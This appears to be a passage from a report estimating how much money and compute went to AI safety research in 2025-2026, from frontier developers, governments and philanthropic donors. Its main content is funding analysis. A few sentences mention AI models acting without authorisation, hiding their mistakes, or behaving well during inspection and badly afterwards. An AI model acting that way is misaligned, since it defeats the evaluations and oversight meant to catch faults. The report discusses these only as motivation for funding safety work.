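A developer's safety budget can grow quickly even as safety's share of research spending falls. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, almost five times as much. If safety's share of that spending had fallen from 12 percent to 6 percent over that year, safety research would still have had about two and a half times as much money.

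The amount of compute and staff a developer gives to safety affects what researchers can do, such as whether they can test a method on a full-sized model. The share of the developer's total is a better guide to whether safety research is likely to keep up with capability research, but only a rough one, since a good idea can matter more than a lot of compute.

Anthropic has signed up for far more compute than it uses today. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If half of that went to research, and safety's share of research compute stayed at 6 percent, safety research would use about $3 billion of compute a year. Each percentage point would then be worth about $500 million a year, so a more precise estimate of the share than one sample week allows would be useful. Anthropic can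 cancel some of the deals, so it may end up with less compute than this.

### What the other developers disclose

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to publish the share of their research compute that goes to safety. Outsiders can estimate developers' total compute. Epoch AI puts xAI at the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 million for OpenAI. Anthropic probably had 1 million or more.

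These totals are useful mainly for showing why comparing percentages can mislead. If OpenAI had given 5 percent of its compute to safety at the end of 2025, its safety researchers would have had about 85,000 H100s. xAI would have needed to give about 13 percent to match that. A smaller company can therefore look more committed because it gives a larger share, yet do less safety research than a larger company.

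It is also hard to tell how much compute Google's and Meta's AI laboratories use, because they share it with much bigger businesses. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents computing to other companies and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content. Epoch AI's best guess is that slightly less than half of Google's total goes to DeepMind, counting the compute that runs its models in the cloud.

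Suppose DeepMind has 2 million H100s and uses 50,000 of them for safety. Google could report this as 1 percent of its total compute or as 2.5 percent of DeepMind's. It could also leave out the chips that serve customers, as Anthropic did, and report an even higher percentage.

How Meta defines safety could matter as much as the total it reports. Outsiders estimated that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's compute went to recommendation systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. If Meta counted systems that detect harmful posts as safety, it could report a large share even if it did almost no research on whether its most advanced models follow instructions. Moderating posts may prevent harm, but Anthropic measured a different activity.

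In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, Soni reported, and it released six cases that day. Such reports are valuable, but they are a bad guide to safety spending, because a company that doubled its monitoring team would probably find more incidents and appear worse than a rival that did not monitor its AI.

If developers published their safety shares, outsiders could check some parts more easily than others. Gan summarises research showing that outsiders can detect and count large amounts of compute, and that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Safety research is harder to tell from capability research, because a training run that teaches a model to admit its mistakes could look exactly like one that teaches it to write better software. An auditor would have to read project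 plans and talk to researchers. Anthropic has promised its outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which ought to be enough for this.

### Counting staff

People who can't see how a company uses its compute often count its safety researchers instead. These numbers are hard to get, and some come from former employees. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks. He estimated that about 16 were left.

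That estimate is more than two years old and shouldn't be taken as OpenAI's current number. It also didn't cover all the company's safety staff. People who build filters, protect models from theft or test whether models can help with cyberattacks do safety work in the broad sense, though they may not work specifically on artificial general intelligence. Counting them could make the total several times larger.

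Reorganisations can also distort staff counts. When OpenAI dissolved its superintelligence alignment team, the team's headcount fell to zero, but members who stayed at the company could have continued the same research on other teams. A developer can also raise its count of safety staff by moving people who review customer complaints into a department called "safety". Counting full-time equivalents partly helps, because fifty engineers who each spend half their time on safety would count as 25 people instead of 50 or none. But somebody still has to decide which of each engineer's work counts as safety, which is the same labelling problem that Anthropic faced with compute.

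Even a perfect headcount could give a very different answer from a measurement of compute. If a developer has 100 safety researchers and 900 capability researchers, and each capability researcher uses three times as much compute as each safety researcher, safety has 10 percent of the staff but only 3.6 percent of the compute. Headcount is the better measure for research that consists mostly of thinking, such as working out what a trustworthy AI system would have to prove about itself, while compute is better for research that involves training many versions of a large model. A headcount also doesn't show whether safety researchers have enough compute, which Leike said was a problem at OpenAI.

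AI agents are making headcounts even less informative, because ten people who supervise hundreds of agents may run more experiments than a hundred people did a few years ago. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. By then Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a short instruction while people supervised.

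The 12 percent is a share of compute and comes from a different month than the count of 30,000 agents, so multiplying the two to get 3,600 doesn't show how many agents work on safety. One agent running a large experiment can use far more compute than hundreds of agents correcting small programs, so the actual number could be much higher or lower.

### Counting publications

Another approach is to look at what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. Google's Gemini estimated from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capability or something else. The paper then converted each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the share of each company's publications that were about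 safety changed over time.

The share of Anthropic's posts about safety fell clearly over the years, while the share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author, who thinks the share should be very high at every developer, was surprised that someone judging only by recent publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The share of a developer's posts that are about safety is weak evidence of the resources it gives to safety. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so a single post can change a year's share by around 17 percentage points. Fitting a smooth curve hides these jumps without adding any information. Classifying each post as either about safety or not can also distort the results. If Gemini gave each of ten titles a 40 percent chance of being about safety, the best estimate would be four safety posts, but the method would count none.

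The three collections also differ because OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to put on their blogs, while DeepMind's index lists research papers. OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic. The author therefore thinks DeepMind's share better reflects how its researchers spend their time than the other two companies' shares do, and warns against comparing DeepMind with them directly.

A bigger difficulty is that companies have reasons to publish some kinds of research and keep others secret. Suppose a company publishes 10 safety papers and 30 capability papers a year, so safety's share is 25 percent. If it then decides its rivals are learning too much and publishes only 10 of the capability papers, safety's share rises to 50 percent, even though the company has given safety research no more staff or compute.

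Secrecy can also make the published share of safety research too low. A company may be right to withhold a paper on how to break a model's protections, because it would help attackers. Safety researchers at DeepMind whom the author knows personally report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. If they are right, DeepMind's published share is lower than its true share partly because of its publication policy, so a low published share wouldn't by itself show that DeepMind neglects safety.

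Anthropic's share may have fallen for a similar reason. The author suggests that the company might have more to say about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool. If Anthropic went from 10 safety posts and 5 others to 15 safety posts and 20 others, safety's share would fall from 67 percent to 43 percent even though the number of safety posts rose by half.

Safety's share of a developer's publications can't be converted into its share of compute either. A few researchers with a small model might write three interpretability papers while a large team trains one frontier model and announces it in a single post. Safety would then account for three-quarters of the publications but perhaps a thousandth of the compute. This example is extreme, but it shows why a company could publish mostly safety research and still find, like Anthropic, that safety uses only a few percent of its research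 compute.

The author suggests that a better version would count preprints, the papers researchers post online before a journal accepts them. This would cover companies that don't keep an organized list of their own research, and it would reduce the influence of marketing departments, which have more say over company blogs than over technical papers. But it would still miss research that companies don't publish, which probably includes much of the work on their most capable models.

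## How much do foundations and donors give?

Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Its public grants in the field came to about $400 million in 2025, four to five times the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is much wealthier and has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience. It has not published how it will divide that money between the two causes, or how much it gives to research on making AI models themselves safe.

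### The OpenAI Foundation's promises

The foundation made the $25 billion commitment in October 2025, when OpenAI completed a reorganisation that left the foundation with 26 percent of the company. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reported that the commitment had no time frame. The foundation could fulfil it by giving $12.5 billion to each cause over ten years, or by giving $24 billion to health and $1 billion to resilience over fifty years.

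In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money is for life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community projects. Some of it counts towards the $25 billion.

| Date | Purpose | Amount | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Health and AI resilience | $25 billion, no deadline | Pledge |
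| March 2026 | All four programmes | At least $1 billion within a year | Pledge |
| April 2026 | Life sciences | $100 million | Award |
| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Pledge |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Grants being finalised |
| October 2026 | 163 community non-profits | $50 million | Award |
| December 2026 | All programmes, previous eight months | $1 billion | Award |
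| December 2026 | All programmes | Several hundred million dollars | Outlay |

TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* relayed the December figures from a press report. If they are right, the foundation approved the full $1 billion well before its year ended but had paid out only part of the money. This is very fast growth for a funder that gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

The table's sums for April to October add up to about $530 million, so at least $470 million of the approved grants must have gone to other work or enlarged those programmes. Some of the rest probably has little to do with safety. In October, for example, the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. The $250 million in the table, which The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*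 reported, is for studying AI's effect on work and helping people who lose their jobs.

### How much is for the safety of models?

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the resilience programme. Around June 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and would name the recipients soon. The programme covers four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, defending important computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety clearly covers evaluation and alignment. Taylor says it includes independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research on preventing or detecting faults.

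Model safety could have received $10 million or $200 million from the OpenAI Foundation by December, and either would fit what the foundation has published. Around the start of October, its home page still gave Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience, and its announcements included no list of resilience grants. If the foundation split $130 million equally among the four areas, model safety would get $32.5 million, a little less than Britain's Alignment Project has raised in total, but nothing suggests an equal split.

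SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, received $17.2 million to detect new pathogens faster, according to its *Building a three day early warning*. Its detection team reads the genetic material in waste water and nasal swabs. This method can detect a virus that is not on any list of known threats, including one designed to avoid those lists. The team needs about fourteen days to get from a sample to a usable result and plans to cut this to three within a year.

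The SecureBio grant is a good example of a problem that money can solve quickly. The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because supplies were too expensive. Most of the improvement should come from better transport, automation and data processing rather than new discoveries. The grant doesn't make AI models safer, but the work would reduce the harm if somebody used one to make a pathogen.

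The OpenAI Foundation gave $7.6 million in 2024, including $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, then at the Meridian Institute, and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million, more than five times as much, but $40.5 million of that was for 208 community non-profits. Its grants for safety research therefore fell from nearly $2 million to at most half a million.

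### Wealth that depends on OpenAI

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, a total of about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $1 billion of grants approved in 2026 is about 0.6 percent of that total.

The value of the foundation's shares can change by more than the $25 billion pledge within months. In October 2025 its stake was worth about $130 billion. At the end of March 2026 OpenAI finished raising $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Insider.gr's *OpenAI* reported. That valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the company at $730 billion before the investment. If the foundation still owned 26 percent at that point, its shares were worth about $190 billion, $60 billion more than five months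 earlier. The shares could lose value just as quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and November 2026, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes.

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, so the foundation would have to find private buyers for a large holding. Raising $25 billion at the end-of-2025 value would have meant selling about 18 percent of the foundation's shares, cutting its stake in OpenAI from 26 percent to about 21 percent. The foundation can give more if it waits and the share price rises, but researchers who think the most dangerous systems are only a few years away would much rather have $1 billion in 2027 than $3 billion in 2035.

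There is some advantage in having a safety donor whose wealth rises with AI. If AI progresses quickly and OpenAI prospers, the foundation will have the most money when the risks are probably greatest. If the whole industry stalls, the foundation will have less money, but there may also be less to worry about. But if a competitor overtakes OpenAI, the foundation might lose most of its wealth while the risks from AI remain as high as ever.

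### Can the foundation pay for criticism of OpenAI?

If a grantee discovered that OpenAI's newest model hides its mistakes, and the news lowered the company's value by 1 percent, the OpenAI Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper. That is more than all the grants it approved in the eight months to December 2026. Its staff might never think about this when they choose grantees, but they work for a charity whose chair also chairs OpenAI's board and whose resilience programme is run by one of the company's founders.

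The programme on young people may present an even sharper conflict. Beaty mentioned lawsuits that blame AI chatbots for worsening mental health crises. A study that found such harm could help people suing AI companies, possibly including OpenAI.

The link between the foundation and the company can also help safety. The foundation's board controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee governs safety practices across the whole company. The OpenAI Foundation described this arrangement in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who had worked at CAISI, joined both the board and the committee. Most donors who find a worrying result about a model can only publish it and hope that the developer responds, but this board could order OpenAI to delay the model. That power matters because a $50 million grant for alignment research would not make up for releasing a dangerous model. Brian Mittendorf,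 an accounting professor who studies non-profits, made a related point to Beaty, saying that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity is as important as whether the wealth goes to charity.

SecureBio had to deal with this conflict because it also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks, sometimes before their release. The grant can be spent only on detection. The team that tests models has its own leaders, budget and tasks, and SecureBio says the grant places no limits on what any part of the organisation can research or publish. These protections are sensible, but they would not entirely remove the worry if the detection team came to rely on the foundation for most of its money. SecureBio's leaders might then fear for their colleagues' jobs whenever the testers had bad news about OpenAI.

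The foundation could avoid some of these conflicts by paying into a fund that outsiders run, as OpenAI did with its gift to the Alignment Project. The foundation would have less say over the research, but people would have more reason to believe the results.

Zaremba defends the foundation's approach by arguing that solving alignment would not be enough to make AI safe. Electricity became safe because people developed insulation and circuit breakers, but also because independent laboratories tested equipment and officials enforced building codes. Zaremba thinks AI needs similar institutions within years rather than decades. AI companies already spend heavily on the safety of their own models, but many organisations that run important systems can't afford good cyber defences.

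This is a reasonable case for spending on resilience, because a hospital with better defences is safer whichever company's model an attacker uses. It is a less convincing reason to give little to model safety. As Zaremba also writes, the field needs independent institutions to evaluate models, and developers are badly placed to fund those. The electrical comparison is also limited because a model, unlike a faulty wire, might behave well during an inspection and badly afterwards, and testers would need new alignment research to catch that.

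### The other large donors

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, roughly 40 percent of it to AI safety. Its 226 public grants in the field averaged about $1.8 million. The true total for AI safety could be higher because Coefficient does not publish every grant, or a little lower because one of the two funds counted covers global catastrophic risks in general. The money also pays for much besides laboratory research, including courses that train people to work in the field.

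| Donor | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | About $1 billion | Outside estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | First half of the year, doubled |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20 million to $40 million | The fund's plan |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The organisation's plan |
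| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million | Outside estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | Half a million dollars at most | Over $130 million | Resilience grants being finalised in June, only partly for model safety |

The figures in the 2026 column are uncertain. Longview Philanthropy, for example, reported a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, a difference of $177 million. Doubling that gives about $350 million for the year, but this could be too high if, say, one donor gave $100 million in the spring and no similar gift follows in the autumn. Gifts could also be counted twice, in Longview's total and in the donor's own, because Longview mostly advises wealthy people on where to give.

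These donors want different things. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and his priorities include speed limits on AI development, off-switches and laws that make developers liable for harm. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit, concentrates on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and how advanced AI systems might cooperate with one another. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 academic grants from a $10 million safety programme, but more of its AI money goes to useful applications and making AI more capable.

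### What might come from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and employees could become larger donors than any of these except the OpenAI Foundation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that all the founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, a founder who owned 1 percent of it would have $20 billion and would have pledged to give away $16 billion, which is 40 times what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

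None of this should count as safety funding yet. The founders promised to give the money away, but they could give it to other causes, such as malaria nets. They may also have to wait after Anthropic goes public before they can sell many shares. Grantees who study Anthropic's models would face the same sort of conflict that SecureBio faces with OpenAI. Even so, some research groups are already planning for more money. Resolution, the alignment group that Geoffrey Irving and former colleagues started, described a possible "enormous influx" from the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic listing in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026).

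### Resolution's conditional grant

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is its biggest yet for technical AI safety, according to Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026). The grant is more than four times the total that the Alignment Project raised for 60 projects, and it exceeds the $100 million to $150 million that Resolution's founders first hoped to raise.

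Only $108 million of the announced total is certain. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Suppose $26 million is for salaries once the group has 40 researchers, and $26 million for compute once its experiments outgrow the first budget. If it recruited only 25 people but needed the extra compute, it would receive $134 million. If it met neither condition, the announced total would have overstated the grant by 48 percent. Resolution has not published the real conditions, so outsiders can't yet say which result is likely.

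A conditional grant is a reasonable compromise for a new organisation. Coefficient does not have to pay for 40 researchers who may never arrive, and Resolution can tell candidates it will have money for them if they join. A series of small grants would protect Coefficient just as well, but Resolution would have to keep applying and could not promise anyone a job beyond the current grant.

Conditions can also distort decisions. A group that will lose $26 million if it has only 39 researchers on a certain date may hire a fortieth it would otherwise have turned down. If funding depends on compute needs, researchers have a reason to choose experiments that use a lot of compute. A good condition would leave some room for judgement, perhaps by making the payment proportional to the number of people hired.

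Resolution needs so much money partly because it intends to use AI to speed up both theoretical and experimental work on alignment, which means paying for model use as well as its own processors. It does not plan any large training runs. It also pays staff well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, but can't match the shares that frontier developers give theirs. Resolution is to pass on a small part of the base grant to other researchers.

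### FAR.AI's many funders

FAR.AI, the non-profit that tested Gemini for manipulation, secured more than $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The main ones were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

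FAR.AI is using the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. It also plans to set up a team to study how governments could verify developers' safety claims, take at least 20 fellows a year and hold a third annual workshop for alignment researchers. It argues that having several funders protects its independence and helps it survive if one of them leaves. If each of the five funders gave $6 million, losing one would cost FAR.AI a fifth of the total, and it could perhaps keep its researchers by cancelling the fellowships. Resolution is starting with Coefficient as its only funder, so it would have no other funding if Coefficient left.

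But FAR.AI has not published how much each funder gave, and the protection would be much weaker if $25 million came from one of them. The funders also overlap, so a list of five supporters may represent fewer than five independent decisions. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn each support FAR.AI directly or through a fund of their own, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that both also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund that supports FAR.AI too.

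Having many funders takes work as well. Each may want a separate application, its own reports and a say in how the money is used. For a group of 15 researchers, this can easily be a full-time job for one employee. Resolution avoids this work, at least for now, because it has a single grant.

### How few people decide?

Coefficient provided about three-quarters of the 2025 money in the table above. If the estimates for 2026 are roughly right, its share will fall to about 60 percent, but Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together will still provide about nine-tenths.

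Few people make these decisions, too. Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety, so each may be responsible for an average of $14 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation had perhaps two people on this work in mid-2026, when it was finalising its $130 million, though it has been hiring since. With so little time for each grant, staff tend to make large grants to people they already know. A researcher's record is often the best available evidence, so this isn't necessarily bad, but it puts good researchers at a disadvantage if they work in countries the grantmakers never visit.

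Donors defend the arrangement mainly by pointing to its speed. Resolution had a confirmed grant six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient. The Alignment Project made its first awards about seven months after its launch, and the largest was probably less than a hundredth the size of Resolution's grant. Speed is an advantage when AI capabilities change within months. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* lists "becoming more agile as we scale" among the organisation's aims.

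However, Coefficient moved quickly partly because it skipped a competition like the Alignment Project's. It usually finds grantees through its own research instead of open applications, and Irving's team was already well known in the field. A government that gave $160 million to a month-old organisation after six weeks would have to answer to auditors and to everyone who had no chance to apply. A private donor can take that risk with its own money, and may be right to do so.

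Smaller funds spread grant decisions among more people. Manifund lets individual experts make grants on their own judgement, sometimes within days, and made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. Lightcone Commons, founded in 2026, aims to run four rounds a year. These funds do less to diversify the sources of money. Lightcone Commons, for example, started with money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

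Depending on one donor is risky because it may lose its money or change its priorities. If Coefficient had cut its 2025 giving by a third, Longview, Tallinn's fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences would have had to double their combined giving to make up the difference. Groups that had signed leases and hired staff would have had weeks or months to find another funder, while competing with each other for the same few. A fall in technology shares could cause such a cut even if donors still supported AI safety, since much of their wealth comes from technology companies.

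A non-profit's spending in one year can be a poor guide to its spending in the next. The expenses of OpenAI's own non-profit fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit arm, Beaty reported. Much of the research presumably continued inside the company, though.

A dominant funder can also influence what researchers are willing to say. If Coefficient believed that a method was promising, a group that depended on it might be slow to publish evidence against the method, even if Coefficient would have welcomed the evidence. The donors' disagreements reduce this risk, because a researcher who loses one funder's confidence may still interest another. They help a $200,000 project more than one the size of Resolution, which only Coefficient and perhaps the OpenAI Foundation could now support alone.

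Large donors could reduce these risks without giving up their speed. They could promise a year's notice before ending support, with enough money to cover it. For an organisation that spends $30 million a year, the guarantee would tie up $30 million that the donor could otherwise give elsewhere. A donor could also limit its share of a mature group's budget to, say, half, but this would only work if other funders could provide the rest.

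## How much does it all come to, compared with spending on AI?

AI safety work probably received between $2.2 billion and $11 billion in money and compute in 2026. Most of that was compute frontier developers used in their own safety research. Only Anthropic has published a measurement of its safety compute. Governments and donors provided roughly $740 million to $1.8 billion. Four American technology companies are on course to spend about $700 billion on data centres and other equipment over the year.

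### Earlier estimates

An early count of the field's funding, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, covered research on severe risks from advanced AI but not subjects such as bias and job losses. It combined grants listed in donors' public databases with rough guesses for everyone else. The figures for 2023 come to about $125 million, including $46 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $30 million from Jaan Tallinn's fund. An estimate for 2017 was about $9 million.

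The count put companies' contribution at $32 million a year. For each of four developers, it multiplied a guessed number of safety researchers by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. Anthropic, for example, was assumed to have 10 to 40 safety researchers at about $600,000 each. The doubling was based on the tax returns of two small non-profits, which don't train frontier models, so the method missed most of the compute. Anthropic's safety research probably used at least $111 million of compute in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

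The figure for universities was even less certain. Academics contributed anything from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending on how much research on transparent or reliable AI counts as safety research. The count included $1 million for them, plus $10 million for the National Science Foundation's new programme.

The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) is the best list of donors for 2025 and 2026. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money appears under more than one funder. The 2026 total includes a guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, only part of which would go to model safety. The bulletin doesn't cover governments or developers' own research. It notes that the big donors other than the OpenAI Foundation have all been in the field for years, so most of the growth comes from long-standing supporters giving more.

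Estimates of company spending still rely heavily on guesswork. The online wiki EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* puts Anthropic's yearly spending on safety and alignment at $400 million to $700 million, or 5 to 8 percent of its costs, and competitors' spending at 1 to 3 percent of theirs. Its Anthropic figures imply total costs of $8 billion to $9 billion, but the company's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). If the wiki's estimate was for 2025, its dollar amounts would be wrong even if its percentages were right.

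### A range for 2026

The table below combines the figures for each kind of funder, in millions of dollars. The cash column uses budgets and awards, because few funders publish what they have paid out.

| Payer | Cash, 2026 | Compute used, 2026 | Pledged but unspent | Main reasons for the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments | 100 to 200 | Not valued | 240 to 400 | Which programmes count; whether Britain's October money is new |
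| Foundations and donors | 640 to 1,640 | None known | 0 to 25,000 | Whether giving grew as expected; how the OpenAI Foundation divides its pledge |
| Frontier developers | 120 to 1,000 | 1,300 to 8,300 | 0 to 270 | Only Anthropic has published a safety share |
| NVIDIA | None known | 0 to 10 | 240 to 250 | Whether researchers got any computing time before the end of the year |
| Total | 860 to 2,840 | 1,300 to 8,300 | Not added | |

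The low value for governments covers only the British, American and Canadian institutes. The high value adds about $20 million a year for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and allows roughly $70 million for the EU, Australia, several Asian institutes and American research grants. Neither value includes China. The unspent pledges are the last three years of the British institute's settlement and, in the high value, the extra £120 million announced in October.

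The low value for donors assumes that Coefficient, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences gave no more than in 2025, that Longview moved no money after June, and that the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing for model safety. The high value uses the forecasts for all of them and includes the foundation's whole $130 million for resilience. Even the low value may exceed what researchers spent during the year, since some awards cover several years.

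Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the fourth quarter was similar, the total for the year is about $29 billion. Research took between 50 and 73 percent of compute, and safety took perhaps 4 to 8 percent of research compute, so safety research used $0.6 billion to $1.7 billion.

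OpenAI's president testified that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The estimates of chips at the end of 2025 suggest that Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together had about twice as much compute as OpenAI, which would bring the four companies' spending on compute to $150 billion. If half of that went to research and 1 percent of the research compute went to safety, safety would account for $750 million. If research took 73 percent and the companies matched Anthropic's 6 percent for safety, the figure would be $6.6 billion.

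The assumption about these four companies accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between the low and high totals, so one more measurement, from OpenAI or Google, would improve the estimate more than perfect information about every government and charity in the table. The true figure is probably in the lower half of the range, because Anthropic presents safety as its main purpose and it would be surprising if every competitor gave safety as large a share.

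Spending on salaries is also a guess. About 600 people across the whole field worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. The low value assumes that developers employed 200 of them at $600,000 each. The high value assumes 1,000 people at $1 million each, who would have to include many working on security and filters.

The table leaves out two sums that could easily be mistaken for AI safety funding. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts include a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches donations, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains. No cash left the company, and the donations may go to other causes. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to put hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027 into investments that benefit the Against Malaria Foundation. The arrangement keeps Coefficient's AI policy grants independent of any financial interest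 in the companies affected, but the money pays for malaria prevention.

### Counting the same money twice

Pooled funds have no row in the table because their money is already in the rows of the governments, companies and donors that pay into them. Listing the funds as well would count some money more than once. For example, OpenAI announced a £5.6 million gift to the Alignment Project, which belongs on a list of company donations. The gift is also part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, which would appear on a list of pooled funds. Because a government institute runs the fund, somebody compiling national totals might also count the whole £27 million as British public spending. Adding these three entries would give £59.6 million for £27 million of support, with OpenAI's gift counted three times.

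A tally avoids double counting if it includes money either when it leaves the original payer or when it reaches the researchers, but not both. Counting by payer is better for a total, while counting by recipient is better for finding out what kind of research the money supports.

Even a careful count can include the same money twice. The early count removed Open Philanthropy's grants to a smaller fund to avoid this, but it included the National Science Foundation's programme in full, although Open Philanthropy was paying for a quarter of it.

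Booking several years' money in one year causes a similar error. NVIDIA announced its five-year, $250 million gift of computing time in mid-October, so at most about $10 million of it belongs in 2026. Booking the full amount in 2026 would overstate that year's funding by at least $240 million. It would also show NVIDIA's support falling to nothing in 2027, the first full year in which researchers could use the computing time.

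The early count had this problem too. Open Philanthropy gave a research centre in Berkeley an $11 million grant to cover five years, but the count lists the full amount under 2021. This made giving seem to jump in 2021 and drop afterwards, although the centre's support may have been quite steady.

Confusing wealth with spending causes much larger errors. The Counterfactual values the OpenAI Foundation's shares at $180 billion, while the foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The $13 billion difference is more than the high estimate of the field's spending in 2026.

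In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, Chuzeville (2026) starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets and asks how much could reach AI safety in the strict sense. Owners first have to be able to sell their shares, then decide to give the money away, then choose safety over other causes. If they could sell half the shares, gave away 5 percent of the proceeds each year and put a tenth of that into safety, the $370 billion would yield only $925 million a year. These percentages are illustrative.

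### How much goes into AI

The largest AI investments are in data centres. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, their capital spending equalled 2.3 percent of US GDP.

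AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* puts the total for four of them, without Oracle, at $496.7 billion in those nine months. Another quarter at the latest pace would bring it to about $700 billion for the year. Some of that spending is on ordinary data centres, which company filings don't separate from AI. The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026) reported that the consultancy McKinsey, which measures investment in AI infrastructure and models, expects about $769 billion for 2026. McKinsey got that figure by doubling the amount for the first half of the year.

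The estimated total for safety is about 0.3 to 1.6 percent of $700 billion. Governments' and donors' part alone is 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

Totals for AI investment can also involve double counting. AIAIAI.FYI adds private investment in AI companies to the technology companies' capital spending and gets about $1.78 trillion since the start of 2025. But if investors put $10 billion into OpenAI, which pays it to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft uses it to build a data centre, the same money is counted twice. The overlap could be large. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors points out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that close to half of OpenAI's reported $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

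Safety's share of AI investment depends just as much on how that investment is defined. Anadolu Agency's *Global AI race drives record investment boom as demand surges across sectors* (2026) reported that McKinsey counted $145 billion of investment in AI infrastructure and models for 2025, while Stanford HAI counted $581.7 billion of AI investment in all. Safety's share would therefore be about four times as high with McKinsey's figure as with Stanford's.

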